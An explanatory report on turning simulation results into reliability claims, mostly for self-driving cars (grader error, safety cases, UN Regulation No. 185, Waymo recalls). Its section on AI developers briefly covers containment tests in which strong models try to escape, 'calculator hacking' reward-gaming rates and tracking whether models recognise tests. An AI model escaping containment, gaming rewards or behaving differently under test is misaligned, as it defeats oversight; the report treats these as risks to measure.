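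Graders agree less with people on harder material. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, kappa between the grader and people ranged from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Graders also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three graders on models that look up documents before answering, and found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66. A tester who reviews every disagreement between such graders may therefore have many cases to review.

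A grader can agree with an expert on most cases and still be poor. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader of mental health conversations agreed with one expert on 86.8% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. The expert considered about nine in ten replies harmful, so a grader that labeled every reply harmful would have agreed slightly more often. The published figures imply that the grader flagged five of the nine replies the expert considered harmless.

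Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. The grader in the running example would have a kappa of 0.90 on a sample with equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations, but only 0.15 on the full million. A small sample also can't establish a grader's specificity. If a grader raises no false alarms on 40 harmless replies, its false alarm rate could still be 7%, which is 70 times the rate in the example.

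Real graders can do better than 99.9%. Williams and colleagues report that their graders flagged only 1.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies for calculator hacking, so the false alarm rate there can't have been much higher. They acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect, and a low flag rate doesn't show how many failures a grader missed.

### Errors by the reviewers

Reviewers can make the same mistakes as graders. Suppose they wrongly call one harmless conversation in 1,000 a failure. In a random sample of 8,910 unflagged conversations, they would wrongly report about nine failures. Each represents 112 conversations, so the estimated failure rate would rise by about 1,000 per million. A second person should therefore check every failure found in the random sample, without knowing why it is in the queue.

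People also overlook things they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. The majority verdict of seven students missed slightly more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

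Conversations may be easier or harder to judge than cells, but the share of real failures among flagged conversations, 8%, is similar. If reviewers missed half of these failures, they would confirm about 45 instead of 90. Failures are thousands of times rarer in the random sample of unflagged conversations.

Epping and colleagues tested remedies with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. One in five unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and, after each answer to one of these, told people whether they were right. When half of the known images showed a cancerous cell, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

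Another remedy was to ask for a probability instead of yes or no, and to adjust the answers using the known images. When one in five known images was positive, groups that gave yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed about 9% after the adjustment, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A tester could similarly mix confirmed failures into the review queue, tell reviewers how they did on those cases, and exclude those cases from the estimate.

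Fatigue may bias the results if the order of the queue isn't random. If reviewers read the flagged cases in the morning and the unflagged sample in the evening, any fatigue mainly affects the cases where a missed failure changes the results most. The tester can put the severe flags first and shuffle the rest. Repeating some of the morning's cases in the evening shows whether the reviewers' standards have changed.

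Seeing the grader's verdict can also influence reviewers, an effect called anchoring. If anchoring led them to accept a fifth of the 1,000 false alarms, they would confirm 290 failures instead of 90. The experts in *MHSafeEval* judged each reply without knowing the grader's verdict. A tester who hides the verdict should also mix unflagged conversations into the queue, because reviewers who see only flagged ones will soon guess what the grader decided. To measure anchoring, the tester can show the verdict to a random half of the reviewers and compare how often each half agrees with the grader.

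## Turning the results into a reliability claim

After the tests, a developer has to tell a regulator, a customer or its own managers how reliable the system is. The developer should claim only what the evidence supports and make clear what would prove the claim wrong.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company claims that a billion simulated miles prove its car is ten times safer than a human driver. The miles come from 200 software versions, and most are uneventful cruising. For the current version, 4.2, the testers drew 3 million cut-ins from the exposure distribution and saw no collisions. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that the car collides in at most one in a million cut-ins. If it meets one cut-in every ten miles, that is at most one such collision every 10 million miles.

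The company can therefore claim that, on dry motorways in daylight, version 4.2 collides with a car cutting in ahead of it at most once in 10 million miles, with 95% confidence and under stated assumptions. The table compares this claim with the announcement:

| Part | Announcement | Supportable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Not named | Collision with a car that cuts in |
| Unit of use | Not named | A mile |
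| Operational design domain | Not named | Dry motorways in daylight |
| Exposure distribution | Whatever the simulator ran | Cut-ins as recorded on these motorways in 2026 |
| Software version | 200 versions together | 4.2 |
| Rate and interval | "Ten times safer" | At most 1 in 10 million, a 95% upper bound |
| Assumptions | None | One cut-in every ten miles; independent runs; a simulated collision whenever there would be a real one |

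The new claim omits the comparison with human drivers, because the company doesn't know how often human drivers have this kind of collision on these roads. If the testers had seen 16 collisions instead of none, they would estimate 5.3 collisions per million cut-ins, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 8.7.

### The floor set by unmodelled situations

The claim covers only the kinds of cut-in that the scenarios describe. On the road, the car will also meet others, such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard. Let b be the bound from simulation, u the share of miles that contain an unmodelled situation, and q the probability of a failure in such a mile. Then, to a very close approximation,

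failure rate ≤ b + u × q.

Suppose one mile in a million lies outside the modelled scenarios and a tenth of those miles end in a collision. Those miles add 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million, to the bound, doubling it to 2 in 10 million. Ten times as many clean simulations would reduce b to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be 1.1 in 10 million, and no number of further runs could bring it below 1 in 10 million.

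The simulator can't supply u or q, so the tester has to estimate them from road driving. By the rule of three, 3 million independent road miles without an unmodelled situation bound u at 1 in a million per mile. That is a tenth of the 30 million failure-free miles needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10 million per mile. But the bound on u holds only if the tester can recognize unmodelled situations when they occur. If the car records only the gap and speed of a cut-in, one where the other driver brakes afterwards will look like an ordinary cut-in.

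Measuring q is harder. To show that it is at most a tenth, the tester needs to observe 30 unmodelled situations without a failure. At one per million miles, that takes 30 million miles, so this approach does not reduce the road testing needed. A cautious tester can instead assume that every unmodelled situation ends in a collision, which gives a total of 11 collisions per 10 million miles. Recreating each newly discovered situation on a test track or in the simulator reduces u, but only for situations that somebody has already encountered.

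A simulator that leaves out part of the car, such as its sensors, creates a similar floor, and more runs can't lower it.

If the bounds on b and u each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which replaces 3/n with about 3.7/n.

### Combining simulation with road evidence

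A simple way to combine road and simulation evidence is to multiply an older version's collision rate on the road by the ratio of the new version's simulated collision rate to the old one's. Suppose version 4.1 had 16 collisions of all kinds in 8 million road miles, or 2 per million, and version 4.2 collides half as often in the same simulated scenarios. The estimate for 4.2 is then 1 per million road miles. Simulator errors matter less here, because an error that doubles both versions' collisions leaves the ratio unchanged. But the ratio doesn't reflect new faults that appear only outside the simulated scenarios, and 16 collisions determine the old rate only to within about 50%.

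Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the road test, and updates it with the road results. A full prior includes a probability for every possible rate, which testers rarely have grounds to give. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers including Littlewood and Strigini, the tester states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some value ε. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those that fit this statement.

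Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most b, where b is now the target and is larger than ε, and the car has driven n miles on the road without a failure. A car with failure rate p does this with a probability of about e^(−np). The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly on ε, because a clean record supports ε less than any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because these are the unacceptable rates most likely to produce a clean record by luck. Bayes' rule then gives

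confidence that the rate is at most b = θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)).

In the example, suppose the simulations and the allowance for unmodelled cut-ins make the tester 90% sure that the rate is at most 2 in 10 million. The target is 1 in a million. The table gives the clean road miles needed, with weaker priors for comparison:

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 2 in 10 million | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
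|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 3.7 million | 5.7 million |
| 10% | 6.4 million | 8.5 million |
| No prior (classical bound) | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

With the strongest prior, the simulations save about 2 million road miles. With a 50% prior, the method needs more miles than the classical bound, but the classical bound has a different meaning. A 95% classical bound means that a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were above the limit, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

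The method depends on where the prior comes from. The 90% has to allow for the random error of the runs and also for a wrong exposure distribution, an inaccurate simulator and missing scenarios, and somebody has to judge how likely those three problems are. The tester can't copy the 95% from the simulation's confidence interval, because that interval includes only the random error. The road miles used for the update must come from the current version. They must also be miles the tester didn't use to form the prior, or the same evidence would count twice.

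The prior bound on the failure rate also has to be lower than the rate the tester wants to claim. If the tester is 90% sure that the rate is at most 2 in 10 million, no number of failure-free miles will support a claim of 1 in 10 million by this method, because the least favourable prior could put the whole 90% between those two values.

To keep any confidence after a collision on the road, the tester must also believe that the failure rate has a lower limit above zero. Without that belief, the least favourable prior assigns the 90% probability to a car that never fails. A single collision rules out such a car, so confidence drops to zero. If the tester is certain that the rate is at least 1 in 100 million, confidence after 5 million miles is 99.8% with no collision and 93% with one.

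### What counts as safe enough

A developer may know the failure rate precisely and still not know whether it is acceptable. Suppose the average human driver in the operational design domain has 2 collisions per million miles, a sober and attentive one would have 1.2, and a regulator has considered a fixed limit of 1. The car's upper bound is 1.5:

| Standard | Limit per million miles | Does the car pass? |
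|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate | 1.0 | No |
| Better than the average human driver | 2.0 | Yes |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 1.2 | No |

An absolute rate is the easiest standard to check, since it needs no data on human drivers. Aviation uses absolute rates, such as the requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour mission that Butler and Finelli considered. But somebody has to choose the number, and a limit that looks strict on a motorway may be unreachable in a city centre.

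The public can understand a comparison with the average human driver, and crash statistics provide much of the data. But a car that only matches the average does no better than a group that includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. A car's average can also hide a weakness. It improves if the car prevents ten collisions between cars but causes one with a pedestrian that any attentive driver would have avoided. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes close to the average-driver standard. It defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. The restriction to comparable situations matters because an automated car limited to dry motorways should not get credit for avoiding crashes on icy country roads.

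The competent and careful driver is a stricter standard, but this driver has no recorded crash rate. Testers have to model the driver, and their choice of model can decide the result, as shown by the differences between the two reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a reference driver, an analysis of behaviour or both, and the guidance would not presume that any approach is better. This flexibility suits different kinds of system, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with different limits.

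### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, both require these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

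The manufacturer must submit a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards, which outsiders audit. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests.

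Manufacturers must combine simulation with track and road tests, and show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, this means understanding its limits well enough to know how far to rely on its results, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft of No. 26. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more testing. A qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 could provide part of the evidence.

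After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, report significant safety events and equip each car with a recorder for safety-relevant data. Mondaq also lists a ban on AI that modifies itself. The ban makes it easier to tie a safety case to a software version, since a car that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the one tested.

The two instruments differ mainly in their legal force. No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under No.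 185, while No. 26 provides for a designated assessor, depending on the country. In Canada, manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards.

No. 185 was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore about 30 January 2027. This agrees with the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date about a month after the June vote. The European Union's 2022 regulation is already in force. It covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks, and includes criteria for judging results from simulators.

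Manufacturers may have to apply No. 185 before they know how authorities will interpret it. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN working group has scheduled the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027. In documents from an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found requirements in No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessing them. In the same documents, Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, whose behaviour is hard to reproduce and whose accidents are hard to explain. A safety case for such a system may have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

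### A safety case for the cut-in

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible arguments about a given context. For the cut-in, the claim is the bound of 2 in 10 million miles, which includes the allowance for unmodelled situations. A reviewer should be able to attack each step of the argument separately:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection |
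|---|---|---|
| The scenarios match the cut-ins on these motorways. | A distribution fitted to recorded traffic | Would another fit give a different rate? |
| The simulator predicts how close the cars come. | 40 matched runs on a test track | The track runs stopped at a speed difference of 10 m/s. What about faster closing speeds? |
| Version 4.2 had no collision in 3 million simulated cut-ins. | A complete log of the runs | Are the runs independent, and did the testers restart or discard any? |
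| The filters removed only invalid runs. | The rules and a list of the discarded runs | Did the testers fix the rules before they saw the results? |
| Unmodelled cut-ins add at most 1 in 10 million. | 3 million logged road miles | Would the log have shown them, and what supports the assumption that only a tenth end in a collision? |

An error in the fitted distribution can change the result considerably. Suppose 30 of the 3 million simulated cut-ins were severe, with a speed difference above 17 m/s, and none of the 30 led to a collision. The probability of a collision in a severe cut-in could still be as high as 10%. This hardly matters if one cut-in in 100,000 is severe, as the fitted distribution implies. But if severe cut-ins are really 40 times more common, they alone could cause up to 40 collisions per million cut-ins, when the claimed bound is one. An error of that size is plausible,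 since De Gelder and colleagues' two fits to the same data produced collision estimates that differed by a factor of 40.

The developer can answer by simulating another 3,000 severe cut-ins. If none ends in a collision, the upper bound on the collision probability in a severe cut-in falls to 0.1%, and severe cut-ins add at most 0.4 collisions per million cut-ins even if they are 40 times more common. The simulation bound then rises from 1 to about 1.4 collisions per million cut-ins, and the developer no longer has to prove which fit is right.

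To answer other objections, the developer needs evidence from outside the simulator. More simulation can't show that the simulated brakes are accurate at a speed difference of 17 m/s, so the developer has to test that on a track or exclude such cut-ins from the claim. Excluding them is honest, but the claim then won't cover some cut-ins that the car will meet on the road.

Since the developer normally writes the safety case, a reviewer should also ask what result would have led the developer to withdraw the claim. If no result would have, the tests provide little support for the claim.

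### The dispute over simulation evidence

Critics of simulation evidence accept that simulators find faults but object to using them to support a failure rate. More runs reduce random error but not errors in the simulation model, so a large test can produce a narrow interval around the wrong failure rate. The doubts Littlewood and Strigini raised in 2011 about the artificial environment and the automatic judge apply here, and cheaper computing does not remove them.

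The people who build the car often build the simulator too, so the simulator may omit the same situations as the car's software. An engineer who has never thought about a trailer swinging into the next lane will leave it out of both the software and the tests. The developer also chooses the scenarios, the filters and the reference driver, and can lower the reported failure rate through a series of choices that each look reasonable.

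Defenders of simulation reply that road testing alone can't provide the evidence either. To show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, each software version would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would put the public at risk. A regulator who accepted only road evidence would have to reject nearly every new version or approve it after very few miles. Simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone.

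They can also point out that simulators make testable predictions. Engineers can compare simulated braking distances with those measured on a track, and Williams and colleagues compared their predicted rates with real conversations after release. Some errors cancel when testers compare two versions of a system in the same simulator. A developer who admits to using a bad simulator is also easier to correct than one who relies on an engineer's unrecorded judgement.

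The disagreement is mostly about whether a simulator that predicts common events correctly will also predict rare ones. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year with human crash and death rates would have about 19 reported crashes a year, enough to check a predicted crash rate to within about 45%. It would have only about 0.1 deaths a year, so checking a predicted death rate would take centuries. The defenders have the stronger case for reported crashes, but the critics have the stronger case for deaths, because a simulated death rate depends on an extrapolation that nobody can check before a large fleet is on the road.

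### What AI developers offer

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, and alerts that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, and blocking further progress if set thresholds are crossed.

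OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

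One part of such a case could concern containment, which OpenAI tests by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts all fail. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that an attempt succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. If a training run leads to 100 attempts, the chance of at least one escape could still be nearly 10%. The claim also has to be tied to a specific version of the model, because the model becomes more capable during training and later versions may succeed where the tested one failed. A safety case for training therefore has to cover models that don't exist yet, whereas a developer of self-driving software can freeze it before testing.

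For finished models, OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to the driving practice, because it predicts a failure rate from recorded use. A claim for GPT-5.4 could have been that the model commits calculator hacking in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, in conversations like the sampled ones, provided that the simulated environment matches ChatGPT. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, which is why the claim needs that last condition. Scores from Anthropic's Bloom and Petri can't replace the failure rate in such a claim.

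Several parts of the practice used for driving are still missing or weak for general-purpose AI. A car's operational design domain may exclude snow, but a general-purpose model has no comparably narrow limits, so an exposure distribution from chat users is a poor guide to use by a customer who connects the model to a hospital's records. There is also no agreed equivalent of the competent and careful driver. For a coding agent, it might be a careful engineer with the same access, but someone would have to measure how often such engineers delete the wrong database. AI developers also have no counterpart to ISO/PAS 34506 for simulated users and tools.

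The reviewer is different too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under No. 185, a manufacturer has to convince a public authority that can refuse approval. An internal reviewer may know the system better, but works for an organisation that loses money when a release is late. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

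That article reports a proposal of 30 November that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This sets an acceptance standard for the safeguards rather than for the failure rate. It could be a sensible place to start while nobody can estimate the rate of the worst failures, but the monitor would need its own reliability claim, stating which failures it catches, how often, for which model and in what use.

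## Checking the claim after release

A claim based on simulation is a forecast, so a developer can test it by counting failures after release. The forecast for version 4.2 was at most two cut-in collisions per 10 million miles, including the allowance for unmodelled situations.

### Setting the test before release

The developer should write down the failure definition before release, because it may later be tempted to argue that a collision doesn't count. The same grader should judge simulated and real events, as OpenAI's graders did for conversations. Otherwise, the simulated and real failure rates may differ because the graders differ.

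The developer has to count exposure (how often the cars meet a cut-in) as well as failures. The forecast was based on one cut-in every ten miles. If the cars meet one every five miles, collisions per mile will double even if the cars handle each cut-in as predicted. The developer then has to correct the exposure distribution but may not need to change the simulator.

The last thing to fix is the number of failures that would refute the claim. Rare, independent failures follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k failures is

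e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose the fleet will drive 20 million miles with version 4.2. If the true rate is exactly the claimed limit, m is 4. Adding up the formula gives the chance of reaching various totals:

| Collisions in 20 million miles | Rate at the claimed limit (m = 4) | Twice the limit (m = 8) | Three times the limit (m = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 8 or more | 5.1% | 55% | 91% |
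| 9 or more | 2.1% | 41% | 84% |

The developer should announce that nine collisions would refute the claim, which keeps the chance of rejecting a true claim below 5%. But a car twice as dangerous as claimed would have only a 41% chance of reaching nine. Over 100 million miles, the threshold would be 29 collisions, and such a car would have a 97% chance of reaching it.

On their own, the data collected after release would confirm the claim only if there were no collisions in 20 million miles. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5 collisions per 10 million miles. A single collision would raise the bound to about 2.4, which is too high to confirm the claim. One to eight collisions would not refute it, but support for the claim would still depend on the simulation.

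The test also assumes that somebody notices every collision. If monitoring misses half of them, a car twice as dangerous as claimed will reach nine recorded collisions only 2% of the time. The monitoring that UN Regulation No. 185 requires should help detect crashes, but failures that leave no damage may be harder to notice.

All the miles have to be driven with version 4.2, which is feasible for a large fleet. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, 20 million miles would take about five weeks.

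### The field record of automated cars

Waymo's record is the best current field evidence for automated driving. Waymo compares its driverless crash rates in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
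| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With a count of three, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be from about 85% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the human rate.

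The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the rate for reported injuries to account for unreported crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are usually more frequent late at night. Waymo also compares its cars with the average human driver, so the results don't show that they match a competent and careful one.

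The comparison also excludes freeways. This matters because Waymo stopped driving on American freeways in November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways because they had entered active construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off or without a real crash. They also excluded two incomplete accounts, leaving 736 incidents. They read each account and judged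 whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe in 22% of cases.

Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. The comparison group, human drivers in the same areas and years, covered about 222 billion miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

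Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 of them as too minor. The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage, excludes freeways, doesn't match the time of day, and has no data after 2024. Teoh and colleagues think reading every crash account will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

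Both comparisons measure how the deployed fleet performs against human drivers. Neither compares a simulated forecast with what happened on the road, so they don't measure how accurate the simulations are. Even with a poor simulator, Waymo's cars could have a low crash rate because they drive cautiously or because remote staff help them. To test the simulator, an outsider would need the crash rate that Waymo predicted before each release.

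### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing down.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and made the car drive on.

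Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. After what the recall report calls "successful validation", the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December and reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

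But the violations continued after Waymo announced software updates. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded five more in November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had counted 23 in total and Atlanta's schools had counted nine. Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release, so it may include violations with another cause.

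On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

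A Poisson calculation gives some support to Waymo's reply. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, a rate of roughly seven a month. Even if the rate had fallen to one a month, the chance of five school months without a citation would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. So citations have probably become rarer, provided that schools and police still record violations as before.

The failure rate remains unknown. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says that the cars pass thousands of school buses safely each week and do better than human drivers. He adds that human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. These figures don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered in Austin, which is needed to compare the two rates.

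Public documents don't settle why Waymo's testing missed the original fault, because the recall report doesn't describe any simulations run before the August release. There are several possibilities:

- **A missing scenario.** Waymo probably had scenarios with school buses, since its software had features for them. But this fault appears only once the car is stopping or waiting. A scenario that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed it.
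- **A wrong simulator.** The fault was in the driving software, so the simulator needn't have been wrong. It could still have hidden the fault, for example if simulated buses always drove off after a few seconds.
- **A narrow failure definition.** A tester who counts only collisions would pass a car that drives past a bus when no child is in the way.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

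A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly can't produce this failure. The system under test therefore has to include the remote staff, with a realistic error rate. Suppose the car requests help at one stopped bus in ten, and assistants answer one request in 500 wrongly. The car would then pass one stopped bus in 5,000 illegally, even with perfect software. At 3,000 encounters a week, that is a violation about every 12 days.

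### Getting in the way of emergency responders

In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Streetsblog. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on developers to fix the problem, pointing out that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to move a car out of the way. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the agency's plan to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them.

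The most likely explanation is a narrow definition of failure. A car that blocks an ambulance for three minutes hasn't hit anything, and any harm to the patient happens elsewhere. The crash comparisons by Waymo and IIHS wouldn't count it either. A tester could instead count a failure whenever an emergency vehicle has to stop or change its route because of the car.

In a related case, a missing scenario seems the more likely explanation. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, the officer was temporarily blocked from view, and the car was in a collision. Waymo may have tested hand signals without testing what happens when the officer is blocked from view partway through. The simulator could also be at fault if its officers always stand in the open and make clear gestures.

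The news reports don't describe what any developer had simulated, so they can't answer the question for either problem. They also don't give the number of emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

### From one failure to a family of scenarios

Rerunning a single recorded failure shows only whether the new version handles that event. Tools like Parashar and Fan's can build scenarios from crash reports, but a tester can also turn one failure into many scenarios by hand:

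1. **Reproduce it.** Rebuild the incident and run the faulty version. If that version passes, the simulation lacks something that mattered on the road.
2. **Choose the parameters.** For the January incident, these could be the car's direction, the road layout, how long the bus waits, what the other traffic does and how the assistant answers.
3. **Vary them.** Two directions, three layouts, four waiting times, three kinds of traffic and four answers (right, wrong, late or none) give 288 scenarios.
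4. **Look for the same cause elsewhere.** The August fault came from software meant to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The tests should therefore include an ambulance approaching from behind while the car waits for a school bus. A crude fix that keeps the car still near every bus might leave it blocking the ambulance.

The 288 variants are for finding and fixing faults, so the share that fails isn't the car's failure rate on the road.

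### Why a fixed test set stops being informative

Suppose a car fails 30 of 300 test scenarios. The developers study these 30 and change the software until the car passes all 300. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the rule assumes that the test scenarios didn't influence the software. If each change fixes only the case that prompted it, the car will still fail about 10% of new scenarios of the same kind.

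Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even if nobody studies the failures. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions that all have a true failure rate of 10%, and their results vary independently. On 300 scenarios, each version fails 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The best of the 50 will typically fail only about 18, or 6%, but it will still fail about 10% of new scenarios.

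The tester should hold out some scenarios that the developers never see and use them only to judge a finished version. The scenarios should be split by incident rather than at random, because variants of one incident are so similar that a fix for some will often fix the rest. Suppose there are 20 recorded incidents with 100 variants each, and the tester holds out six incidents. A car that passes all 600 held-out variants has passed only six independent incidents. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of new incidents it would fail is therefore 39%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent trials.

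Held-out scenarios also become less reliable as a test with reuse, because each time developers see the result and change the software in response, they tune it a little to the held-out set. The tester should limit how often anyone uses the set and tell the developers only the overall result. If developers need to study a particular failure, the tester can move that incident to the development set and replace it with a new one from the road. For language models, the tester should also not publish the held-out prompts, since a later model might train on them.

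Waymo's school-bus update passed validation, but violations still followed. Overfitting could explain this, and so could new causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake. The recall report doesn't specify which scenarios the validation used or whether the engineers had already seen them.
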